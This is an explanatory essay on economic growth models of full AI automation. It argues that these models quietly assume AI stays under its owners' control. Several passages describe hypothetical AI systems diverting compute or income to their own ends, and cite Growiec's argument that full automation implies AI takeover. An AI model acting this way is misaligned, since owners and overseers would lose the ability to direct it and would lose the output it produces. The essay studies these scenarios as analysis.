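# Full-automation growth models and the assumption that AI stays under its owners' control

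## What the models predict and what they assume about control

Full-automation growth models are economic models in which machines can do every task that production requires. Economists use them to work out how output, wages and the distribution of income would change if artificial intelligence (AI) could do any work that people do. Most of these models extend older theories of economic growth. They count AI systems, and the computers and robots that run them, as capital and credit everything these systems produce to human owners.

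These models predict growth far above modern rates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates that income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, and defines "explosive growth" as world growth above 30 percent a year. In Hanson's (2001) model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once machines can replace workers. In many models of this kind, the share of income that people earn by working also falls towards zero, so nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

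These results depend on a premise that modelers seldom state, here called the control assumption. The assumption is that AI does the work its owners intend, that the owners receive the proceeds and can spend them, and that both remain true as AI comes to do nearly everything.

### Capital, labour and the limits to growth

Economists sort the inputs to production into capital and labour. Capital (K) is the stock of durable things that people make to produce other things, such as factories, lorries and computers. Labour (L) is human work. A production function is a formula, Y = F(K, L), that gives output (Y) for any amounts of the two. It usually also includes a term A for technology, the stock of known methods. The labour share is the fraction of total income that people receive for working. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses an average labour share of 0.61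 for the United States between 1968 and 2019.

Capital can accumulate because people save a fraction s of output Y and turn it into new machines. A fraction δ of the existing stock K wears out each year, so the stock changes by sY − δK over the year. Labour cannot grow this way because firms cannot produce more workers.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms choose when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is above one, firms can largely do without the scarce input, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits output however much firms have of the other. Growiec and colleagues give about 0.6 as the usual estimate for capital and labour.

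With a labour share of 0.61, an elasticity of 0.6, and a fixed workforce and technology, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 26 percent. Ten times the capital raises it by about 73 percent, and no amount of capital can raise it above roughly 2.1 times its starting level. Wear and tear rises in proportion to the stock, so at some point all saving goes into replacing old machines and accumulation stops. Lasting growth in income per person then has to come from better technology.

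### When labour can be manufactured

Now suppose that a firm can build a machine that does whatever a worker does. The labour input becomes H + M, where H is human work and M is machine work, and output can be used to buy more M. Standard production functions have constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Saving could not double every input while labour was entirely human, but it can once machines supply the labour. Firms split their investment between ordinary equipment and machine workers in the most profitable proportion, and once human work is a negligible part of the total, output is proportional to the whole stock of machines. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula Y = AK. Returns to investment no longer diminish, so reinvestment alone sustains growth.

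*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which production consists of many tasks. Capital does the automated tasks, labour does the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If from some date capital can do every task, output becomes AK and grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, A. As long as technology keeps improving, A rises, and the growth rate of output rises with it.

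This result depends on automating every task. In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Growth stays steady, and workers still end up with about two thirds of all income, because the few things only they can do are essential and expensive. An economy in which AI does 99.9 percent of tasks can therefore behave very differently from one in which it does them all. So if checking and directing AI systems is a task, and only people can do it, the AK result does not follow.

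Research offers a different route to faster growth. A common way to write it is

Ȧ = S × A^φ,

where Ȧ is the yearly addition to technology, S is the number of researchers, and φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, S / A^(1−φ). With φ below one, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower progress. Constant progress needs a research workforce that keeps growing, and the two rates stand in a fixed relation:

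growth of technology = growth of researchers / (1 − φ).

This is called semi-endogenous growth. If φ were −1, a research workforce growing by 2 percent a year would sustain progress of 1 percent a year. Human populations cannot grow much faster than 2 percent a year for long. A population of AI researchers that grew by 15 percent a year would sustain progress of 7.5 percent a year.

Full automation of research also creates a feedback loop in which more capital produces more research, which raises output, which can be invested in more capital. Davidson likens it to the period before about 1880, when more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Aghion and colleagues replace S with K in the equation above and show that, for any φ above zero, income becomes infinite in a finite time. Income can't actually become infinite, so some limit outside the equations must eventually slow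 growth.

Growiec and colleagues think thermodynamics limits growth. In their view, technical progress consists of better instructions, but any physical action, including a computation, requires a minimum amount of energy. An AK model with unbounded progress in A ignores that minimum. In their own model, growth can rise only to the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year if past trends continue. The models therefore differ on whether growth accelerates without end or settles at a high rate, but in all of them, an input that does human work and can be manufactured removes the old ceiling on growth.

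### A benchmark economy

It helps to have one economy simple enough to work out by hand. The one below is an illustration; its numbers come from no published model and are not a forecast. AI does all the work, human labour adds nothing, and technology does not change. Output each year is 0.40 of the capital stock, capital depreciates by 0.05 of itself, and people save half of output. The growth rate is then

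0.5 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.15,

or 15 percent a year with continuous compounding. Starting from a capital stock of 100, output is 40. People consume 20 and invest 20, wear takes 5, and the stock grows by 15.

| Year | Capital | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 212 | 85 | 42 |
| 10 | 448 | 179 | 90 |
| 20 | 2,009 | 803 | 402 |

The economy doubles every 4.6 years, which is a growth rate about half the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. To reach that threshold, people would have to save 87.5 percent of output, or each unit of capital would have to yield 0.70 instead of 0.40. Each drop of ten percentage points in the saving rate lowers growth by four percentage points, and growth stops at a saving rate of 12.5 percent.

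### Three parts of the control assumption

Each number in the benchmark depends on an assumption about control. The 0.40 includes only output that the owners want. The saving rate applies to all of that output, so all of it must reach people who can choose whether to spend or reinvest it. Both numbers also stay constant while the capital stock grows twentyfold and people contribute nothing to production. The control assumption therefore has three parts, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

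Direction means that AI does the intended work. If a restaurant's cook ignores the menu and makes what he likes, the owner still collects every bill and can spend the money as she pleases, but the kitchen's effort goes into dishes that fewer customers want.

Appropriation means that the owners get the proceeds and can spend them. If a restaurant's cook follows the menu and the tables are full, production is going as planned, but this part of the assumption fails if the manager pockets a third of the takings. It also fails if the money reaches the owner's bank account but the bank will not let her withdraw it, which is why the definition includes the power to spend.

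Durability means that direction and appropriation both last as AI's share of production nears one. Suppose an ageing shopkeeper hands her nephew the stockroom, then the hiring, and finally the chequebook. For years the shop runs as she wishes and she receives the profits. But by the time her nephew decides to run things differently, she no longer knows the suppliers or how to read the accounts, so she can neither notice in time nor take over again. The good years would not have revealed this weakness, because she was still doing part of the work herself.

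Growth models can represent some of this. For example, lowering the 0.40 figure would capture a constant loss of direction, and a tax-like deduction would capture a constant loss of appropriation. Durability is harder to represent because it concerns how those quantities change with the process the model describes. Today's economy provides only weak evidence about durability, since people still do most of the work.

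### How machines became capital

The assumption entered the literature with models of much simpler machines. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that reduce the labour and raise the capital needed to make a product, to explain why rich and poor countries differ so much in output. In an earlier discussion paper with nearly the same title, Zeira (1995), machines replace workers and perform the same job. It is harmless to say this of a loom or a crane, but saying it of AI makes the direction part of the control assumption.

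Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, sets out the choice that a producer faces. One unit of good i takes either l(i) units of labour with k(i) units of simple tools, or a machine that embodies m(i) units of capital. With a wage w and a capital cost R, the producer buys the machine when

R × m(i) ≤ R × k(i) + w × l(i).

The only cost of a machine in the model is its price, with no term for monitoring it or for work it might do for its own purposes. Zeira calls machines "servants" whose number can grow without limit, unlike scarce humans, and finds that growth can then continue for ever if productivity is high enough. He also assumes that m(i) rises towards infinity for the hardest jobs, such as chief executive and engineer. People therefore keep the directing jobs in his model because replacing them never becomes cheap, but they no longer keep those jobs under full automation.

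Hanson went further than Zeira and modelled machines intelligent enough to do any job. His simplest model is Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where M is now ordinary computers and L is the sum of human workers and machine intelligences. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. While machine intelligence costs too much to build, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once building it becomes profitable, the labour term behaves like computer capital, whose price keeps falling, and growth rises to 45 percent a year. Reserving some jobs for humans (a share of 0.05) lengthens the economy's doubling time from 18 to 27 months. Wages fall along with computer prices and may drop below what a human needs to live.

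Hanson says explicitly that people's incomes can rise rapidly in his model if they keep a constant fraction of capital. Investors will pay for new machine intelligences only if they can recover the cost from what the machines earn. He names two arrangements that would allow this: people own the machines, or the machines are autonomous and repay their debts. The equations are the same in both cases, even though an owner can claim everything a machine earns and a creditor can claim only what the machine owes. Both arrangements assume that someone can make the machine pay.

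Aghion and colleagues applied this approach to modern AI. They restate Zeira's model as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. Income per person then grows at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, raising α from one third to nine tenths raises growth from 1.5 to 10 percent. They present AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least two centuries old, so they can check the model against the historical record. They rightly object that Zeira's simple version predicts rising growth and a rising capital share, neither of which occurred in the twentieth century. The record is less useful on the question of control, because people directed the machines in every historical case. Later work still classifies machines as capital. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use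 "capital" for all reproducible factors, including compute and robots.

A tractor fits this treatment well. A person drives it, the farmer can see which field it has ploughed, and a second tractor costs about as much as the first. If the farmer dislikes the result, he can take out the key. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, fits less easily. Deciding what to do next is part of the agent's job, so there is no human driver whose judgement can check the machine. Software can also be copied at almost no cost, so the number of agents at work, and where they run, need not depend on what an owner bought.

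Economists assign a company's profits to its shareholders even when managers with aims of their own run it. Auditors, judges and rival managers keep those managers in line, but under full automation AI does all of these jobs too. Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, complains in online comments that his colleagues tacitly assume AI is "a tool in people's hands". He argues that "all tasks" has to include managerial, political and strategic decisions. A firm that automates everything except its chief executive makes that person a bottleneck, and a rival that automates the post as well can drive it out of the market. He concludes that automating all tasks implies an AI takeover. Competition would explain why firms hand over decisions, but his conclusion also requires AI systems that use those decisions for ends other than their owners'.

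### Dividing inputs into hardware and software

Growiec's dissatisfaction with the usual categories led him and his co-authors to propose others. Capital and labour separate machines from people. Growiec and colleagues separate physical action from information. Hardware (X) performs the action, and consists of human physical labour L and physical capital K, including computers. Software (S) supplies the instructions, and consists of human cognitive work H and digital software Ψ. The production function is

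Y = F(X, S) = F(L + K, H + Ψ).

Production requires both hardware and software, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Digging a hole, for example, takes both an excavator and instructions for using it. Within each category, people and machines can replace one another. The digital part of software is Ψ = A × ψ × χK, where A is the stock of technical knowledge, ψ is the skill of the algorithms and χK is the part of capital made up of computers. Human cognitive work also depends on A, but its other components are the number of people and their average skill, neither of which can grow without limit.

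In the older models, "automation" covers two processes. Mechanization replaces human muscle within hardware and has been under way on a large scale since about 1800. Automation in the narrower sense replaces human thought within software and began in earnest around 1980. Workers displaced during the Industrial Revolution found new jobs, but many of those jobs were cognitive, so the precedent offers little reassurance about what happens when machines take over cognitive work as well.

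Growiec and colleagues find that in the United States between 1968 and 2019, software grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent. They calibrate an elasticity of substitution of 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software, so over that period the two were strong complements and human thinking was the bottleneck. They forecast that with transformative AI, able to do all economically essential work without human help, digital software will become a substitute for human thought, hardware will become the scarce factor, and growth will follow the growth of computing power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework, reaches the same result for compute and robots together. This predicted reversal follows from the assumption that the last essential cognitive tasks become automatable, and the historical data cannot confirm that it will happen.

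The model represents decisions explicitly, which is useful for studying control. A capital–labour model does not separate an AI system's choices from the rest of K, while this one includes them in Ψ, the supply of instructions that set everything else in motion. But it still adds H and Ψ together, so instructions with the same information count the same whether they come from a person or an AI system, and every instruction goes towards output as the owners count it. The basic framework also leaves out legal limits on copying software. When the labour share falls towards zero, Growiec and colleagues suggest redistributing the returns to compute or spreading ownership of compute, but either remedy requires people to receive those returns first.

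They acknowledge that the framework is too simple to inform questions such as alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short online summary of the paper, Growiec predicts that AI will substitute for human cognitive work and that the labour share will collapse, provided that no catastrophe from misaligned AI comes first. He attaches no such condition to his prediction of faster growth, and he writes in the same summary that he expects this growth most likely not to benefit humanity.

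## Finding the assumption in task-based models of wages and output

Growth models have no line labelled "control". The assumption sits in several ordinary lines, and a reader can find it by putting four questions to any model:

1. How does AI enter production? The answer is in the production function and in any limit on total AI capacity. If all of that capacity goes into output that the owners want, the model assumes direction.
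2. Whose consumption appears in the resource constraint? This is the accounting line that lists the uses of output, most simply Y = C + I, where C is consumption and I is investment. In the benchmark economy, people consume or invest all of the output, which leaves nothing for anyone else.
3. Who receives the payment for AI's work? In a competitive market an input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. If this payment goes to human owners, the model assumes appropriation.
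4. Whose welfare does the model maximise? Economists often solve a model by finding the path that gives some person or group the most satisfaction over time. The preferences of that person or group then settle how much the economy saves.

It helps to ask each question twice, first about an economy where people do most of the work and then about one where AI does nearly all of it. If the answers are the same, the model assumes that owners' control of AI lasts.

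The answers also help sort a model's results. Some results follow from the production function and market prices alone. These technological results hold whoever owns the machines, although they can fail if the machines do something other than the intended work. Other results depend on the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4, and fail if people do not receive the income.

### Tasks in order of complexity

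In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh divide human work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding questions and reading students' faces. In their view, new jobs only recombine such tasks. A prompt engineer decides what output is wanted from an AI system, drafts a request, and reads and judges the result, all of which people did long before the job existed. So once machines can do every small task, workers cannot escape automation by moving to new occupations. The March 2024 version of the paper calls AI with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI).

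The tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a great deal. An automation frontier moves through this ranking at an exponential rate that the model takes as given, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the performance of the best chips doubles about every two years. For each task, the amount done is

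y = k + ℓ below the frontier,

y = ℓ at or above the frontier,

where k is capital and ℓ is labour. Total output combines all the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one.

The answer to the first question is in the plus sign. Below the frontier, a unit of capital does exactly what a unit of labour does, with no deduction for checking it and no possibility that it does something else. The answer to the other three is a single representative household, which stands for the whole population, owns all the labour and capital, and collects both the wages and the rent on capital. When the capital stock can grow, a representative agent also decides how much to save. A fall in wages therefore only shifts the household's income from wages to rent.

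Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. The table below shows a small example with one unit of labour, four units of capital, a technology level of one and an elasticity of 0.5. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
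| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first the wage rises, because automation makes the economy more productive while people remain scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Later it falls as workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, some people work at the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns what a unit of capital earns. The wage then stops falling, even though a fifth of all tasks still need a person. More capital postpones the fall. With nine units instead of four, the wage at 80 percent automation is 3.2 rather than 1.0. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1.0 however much capital there is.

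Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of this race. The deadlines in the two AGI scenarios come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Full automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period | Grows at about the pace of advanced countries over the past century | Rise for ever at a similar pace |
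| Baseline AGI | Within 20 years | Grows much faster than under business as usual | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Within 5 years | Grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual | Collapse, but sooner |
| Early burst of automation | Never; a long tail of hard tasks remains | Keeps growing | Collapse at first, then rise with output once capital has caught up |

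The wage collapse under full automation is a result of the technology. Korinek and Suh show that it happens however much the household saves. As the table above shows, the wage at 100 percent automation does not depend on how much capital there is. It does not depend on who owns the capital either, as long as the owners hire at market prices. (If AI diverts part of its capacity, the wage ceiling moves, as a later section shows.) When Korinek and Suh add a scarce fixed factor such as minerals, growth eventually stops and wages still collapse.

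For wages to rise in the business-as-usual and early-burst scenarios, capital must also keep up with automation. Somebody must receive the income from machines and invest it in more machines of the kind that people work alongside. That investor need not be human, but if it spent the income on other things, capital would fall behind automation and wages would not keep rising.

The step from output to living standards does require human owners. Suppose the economy in the table reaches full automation and its capital grows to 99 units. Output is then 100, and the household receives all of it, 99 from the capital it owns and 1 in wages. If the income from capital went elsewhere, the household would live on 1, even though the equations for output and wages would be unchanged.

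Two of the paper's extensions depend on lasting limits on automation. In one, society reserves some jobs for people even though machines could do them; Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing. In the other, society slows automation down, which helps workers but gives up a growing share of output. Both policies require people who can enforce a restriction that firms would profit more and more from breaking.

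### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In the AGI scenarios, the economy reaches full automation within a fixed number of years. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies where such an economy ends up as computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, discloses that he has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

In his model, the amount done of each kind of work is

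X = L + Q / α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, so enough compute can do anything. Restrepo includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and social work. He argues that a large enough amount of compute could make up for a therapist's missing human touch.

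He also assumes that AI systems need no human input, guidance or effort. This excludes supervision labour, which a later section adds back. The limit on compute also leaves out any compute that AI systems divert to their own purposes. The compute used in all kinds of work cannot exceed the economy's total, and the only uses counted are production and, in an extension, research.

The main results rest on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can grow without limit only if bottleneck work also does, or if the marginal value of that work becomes infinite. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science, logistics, decision making, national security and policing. Supplementary work is valuable but can stay fixed while the economy grows. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples.

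Compute eventually enters every bottleneck. If people alone did some essential task, the rest of the economy would expand while that task stood still, and moving some compute into it would raise output. Once compute is at work everywhere, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute it saves, and the economy can add up people and computers in the same unit. When all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

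Y = A × (total compute + compute equivalent of all human work),

where A is the output that one unit of compute yields. Supplementary work that stays in human hands adds a further term that does not grow with compute. Output is therefore linear in compute, as it is linear in capital in an AK economy, and in the long run it grows as fast as compute does.

Wages follow from the same formula. Suppose replicating a translator's most demanding work takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit yields 0.02 units of output. The translator then earns 20, whether the economy has a million units of compute or a trillion. A higher wage would lead firms to use compute instead. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute equivalent of their skills, because firms would otherwise automate that work too.

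Since wages stop growing and output does not, the labour share tends to zero, though it may not get close to zero for a long time. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and, based on a 2023 estimate, that of all the world's computers at 10^21. On these figures, the world's computers equalled between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Their total computing power would have to double roughly 23 to 30 times from its 2023 level before eight billion people supplied less than 1 percent of all computing power.

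How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Wages can then jump up or down, and they always drop for a group of workers when firms automate its last task.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and produced in the old way, they would make 1 percent of the old output, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. An economy that already uses its resources as well as possible cannot raise output this way, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

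This is consistent with the wage collapse in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* because the two comparisons have different starting points. In the table above, the wage is 1.0 before any automation, 2.6 when machines can do half the tasks, and 1.0 at the end. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy without compute, while Korinek and Suh compare it with the high wages partway through automation. Workers today already use a lot of capital, so the second comparison seems to fit their prospects better.

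The wage floor also depends on its own assumption about control, that people can leave the AI economy and take with them whatever they need to produce. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument breaks down if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. He replies that total income from everything except compute would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". He is again assuming appropriation, this time for land and minerals.

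When AI does research as well, growth speeds up. If compute grows at the rate g, output grows at

g × (1 + 1/β),

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β equal to 2 and compute growing by 10 percent a year, output grows by 15 percent. There is no explosion, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given rather than letting output pay for more of it.

That choice also leaves the second question largely unanswered. The production model does not divide output between consumption and investment, so its growth results do not depend on who saves. On the third question, Restrepo states explicitly that most income goes to the owners of compute. He considers welfare only when working out the best share of compute to give to research. There he maximises the welfare of an unspecified "we", who weigh present against future consumption, and he treats the economy's aggregate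 output as theirs to allocate over time. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 2 percent and logarithmic utility (a standard assumption about preferences), the best research share is 29 percent. Without discounting, it would be 33 percent. AI systems that were more patient than their owners would therefore choose a different share, but the long-run growth rate would be the same.

Growth in line with compute, the cap on wages and the vanishing labour share are thus technological results. Human prosperity depends on the income from compute, which Restrepo proposes to spread through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource. Both proposals need institutions that can collect the money. This is harder than it looks, because the work he lists as bottlenecks includes decision making, national security and policing. AI would eventually do most of that work, including most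 of the enforcement of the ownership claims that determine who receives the income. Human judges might remain, since judicial work may be supplementary, but they would depend on largely automated police to carry out their rulings.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Restrepo's results describe a limit but give no date for reaching it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a similar task-based approach to work out how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. The five economists published it in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. They used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant, and they state that their views are not necessarily those of the company or the institute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the equations and parameters are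 public, and anyone can change them in an online tool.

The model stops well short of full automation. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers, and there are no advances in robotics. Output combines many separate instances of tasks (one contract review, for example) with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. For each instance,

y = A × a_L × ℓ + a_K × k,

where A is the stock of ideas, and a_L and a_K are the productivities of labour and capital in that task. Firms use whichever is cheaper. AI either makes a worker more productive or does the task outright, in which case the work counts as capital. The gain in the economy's overall productivity is approximately

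labour share × tasks AI affects × share of instances done with AI × gain per instance.

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is in logarithms and means that AI raises productivity in a task by about 57 percent. If AI did less of what its users wanted, the gain per instance would be smaller, but the paper assumes a value for that gain and does not connect it with control.

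They compare each of three scenarios to an economy without AI, and they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
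| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Unemployment rises because displaced cognitive workers need time to find jobs elsewhere and their wages fall too slowly to keep them employed. In the extreme scenario, those wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher. Faster research plays almost no part even in that scenario, where the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, partly because research still depends on physical tasks that AI does not do.

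The resource constraint is Y = C + I + R, where R is research, which the government pays for with a tax on households. Korinek and colleagues do not specify how the rest of output divides between consumption and investment, noting that some of the capital may be financed from abroad. The returns on capital "accrue to capital's owners", whom they do not identify. They do not maximise anyone's welfare or model saving decisions, and instead assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate.

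That assumption implicitly ties workers' wages to the returns owners expect. It rests on a model in which households hold more wealth when the return is higher, which they would do only if they expected to receive that return. If the capital stock rose by 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21.3 percent above the path without AI rather than 32.4 percent, and the average wage would be 9.2 percent below that path instead of 9.7 percent above it. Owners who doubted that they would keep the proceeds of AI might well invest less, and workers would then lose too.

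Given the supply of capital, the figures for GDP, the labour share and unemployment are technological in the sense used here, except that they also depend on frictions in the labour market. The claim that people gain overall also depends on how much of the capital income they receive. Labour income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so practically the whole increase in GDP is capital income. If GDP without AI is 100, GDP with AI is 132.4, of which about 73 is capital income. With output unchanged, people as a whole would be worse off than without AI if about 45 percent of that capital income did not reach them.

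The same condition applies to compensation. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They warn that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent. The calculation shows that there would be enough money for the transfer, but it assumes that a government could collect it.

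The paper lists catastrophic risks, political economy, business cycles and financial disruption among the forces it leaves out, and adds that all of these "could be important in any of our scenarios". The first two cover most of what could go wrong with control. The accompanying survey of 10,980 US adults doesn't ask about control either. Its five questions concern what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will search for a job. For a horizon of 2030, this simplification is defensible in the modest scenario, where AI does 4 percent of all work, but harder to defend in the extreme one, where AI does 30 percent and the share is rising fast.

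### Artificial labour as a separate input

All three models treat AI as capital or as compute that somebody owns. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft dated 6 October 2026, give it a category of its own. They add "artificial labour", written Λ, to physical capital K and human labour L:

Y = K^α × M^(1−α),

M^ρ = (1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ.

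M combines human and artificial labour. Artificial labour performs a share β of the tasks, and a^θ measures how much AI raises people's productivity in the rest. The parameter ρ, which lies between zero and one, sets how easily the two kinds of labour can replace each other.

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation can pay for itself. Until then, part of the investment comes from the savings of workers, whose incomes automation may be eroding. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from capital income and artificial-labour income cover the full cost of maintaining the automated system and extending it to more tasks. Suppose physical capital earns a third of output, artificial labour earns half of the remaining two thirds, and the owners of both save 30 percent of this income. Their savings are then 20 percent of output, so breakaway occurs if maintaining and extending the system costs no more than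 that.

More automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output and every machine stays under its owner's control. In the same example, if artificial labour's part of the two thirds rises from 50 to 70 percent while output falls by a tenth, the owners' savings rise from 20 to 21.6 percent of the original output. They rise because the people who finance automation receive a larger share of the smaller total. The programme can continue if the extra savings also cover the higher cost of automating further tasks.

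The new category leaves AI under its owners' control. Edhan and Hellman describe artificial labour as "capital-like in accumulation and ownership", and its owners receive its marginal product and decide how much to save, just as the owners of physical capital do. As in the other models, all of artificial labour's capacity goes to producing output. The model tracks savings but does not specify anyone's consumption. Edhan and Hellman maximise only an investor's surplus, defined as the savings available to the automation programme minus its cost. This objective excludes human welfare, which they leave to models that specify preferences and the distribution of income.

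Treating artificial labour as a separate category makes the control assumption easier to relax. In the Anthropic Institute's model, income from AI is mixed with income from lorries and buildings, so a modeller would first have to separate them. Here one line gives the income of artificial labour and another gives the saving rate applied to it, so a modeller can change who receives that income without changing the production function.

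Breakaway would still occur after such a change. The condition for it depends on how much of each kind of income is saved, and Edhan and Hellman note that the allocation of ownership claims determines who receives the income. If AI systems received it and saved at the same rate, the condition would hold at the same point, but it would then describe AI-held capital that can finance its own growth. A later section discusses this case.

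Technology also determines the effect on workers' incomes. More artificial labour raises total labour income if its elasticity of substitution with human labour is below 1/α, and lowers it if the elasticity is higher. When α is one third, the threshold is three. Near full automation, total labour income can vanish because few jobs are left for people, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Everyone without such a job would need income from owning capital or artificial labour, or from people who own them.

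## Finding the assumption in compute-centred growth models

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Compute-centred models derive it from investment decisions, then calculate how much human work the computers can replace. In all of these models, investment buys computing power, which, along with better algorithms, allows AI to take over more tasks. This automation raises output and speeds up research, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calls this an "automation feedback loop".

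The four questions from the previous section lead to two points in the loop where control matters. The first is the formula that converts computing power into useful work, which assumes direction if all of that power does what the owners want. The second, later in the loop, is the decision about how much output to consume and how much to reinvest. Modellers often give this decision to a planner who acts for people and can allocate everything the economy produces, which assumes appropriation.

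### From compute to capability

Davidson's 2021 report reviewed what existing theories of growth imply about advanced AI. According to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that literature supports both routes to explosive growth described in the first section, automating research and substituting capital for labour. Most economists did not expect explosive growth. In a 2018 survey cited in the same summary, the median expert forecast was for global growth of 2 percent between 2010 and 2100.

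Trammell and Korinek, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the second route more reliable. They find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if humans still did the research, whereas automating research alone might not. Both routes are claims about what AI can do and don't address whether it does what its owners want.

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff links an AI system's abilities to the compute used to train it. Takeoff is the transition from AI that does a small share of human work to AI that does all of it. Later work also uses two of the model's parameters. One is the compute needed to train an AI system that can do every task. The other, which Davidson calls the FLOP gap, is how much less compute is needed for AI to start having a significant effect on the economy. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps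 that computers perform.) Both are expressed in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that full automation takes a training run of 10^34 operations, the gap is a factor of 10^4, and machines can already do 10 percent of tasks. The automated share stays at 10 percent until training runs reach 10^30 operations. If it then rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 55 percent at 10^32 and 100 percent at 10^34. With a gap of only 10^2, the share would still be 10 percent at 10^32, and the last two tenfold increases would automate the remaining 90 percent. A narrow gap therefore gives people less time to notice problems with AI while they still do most of the work.

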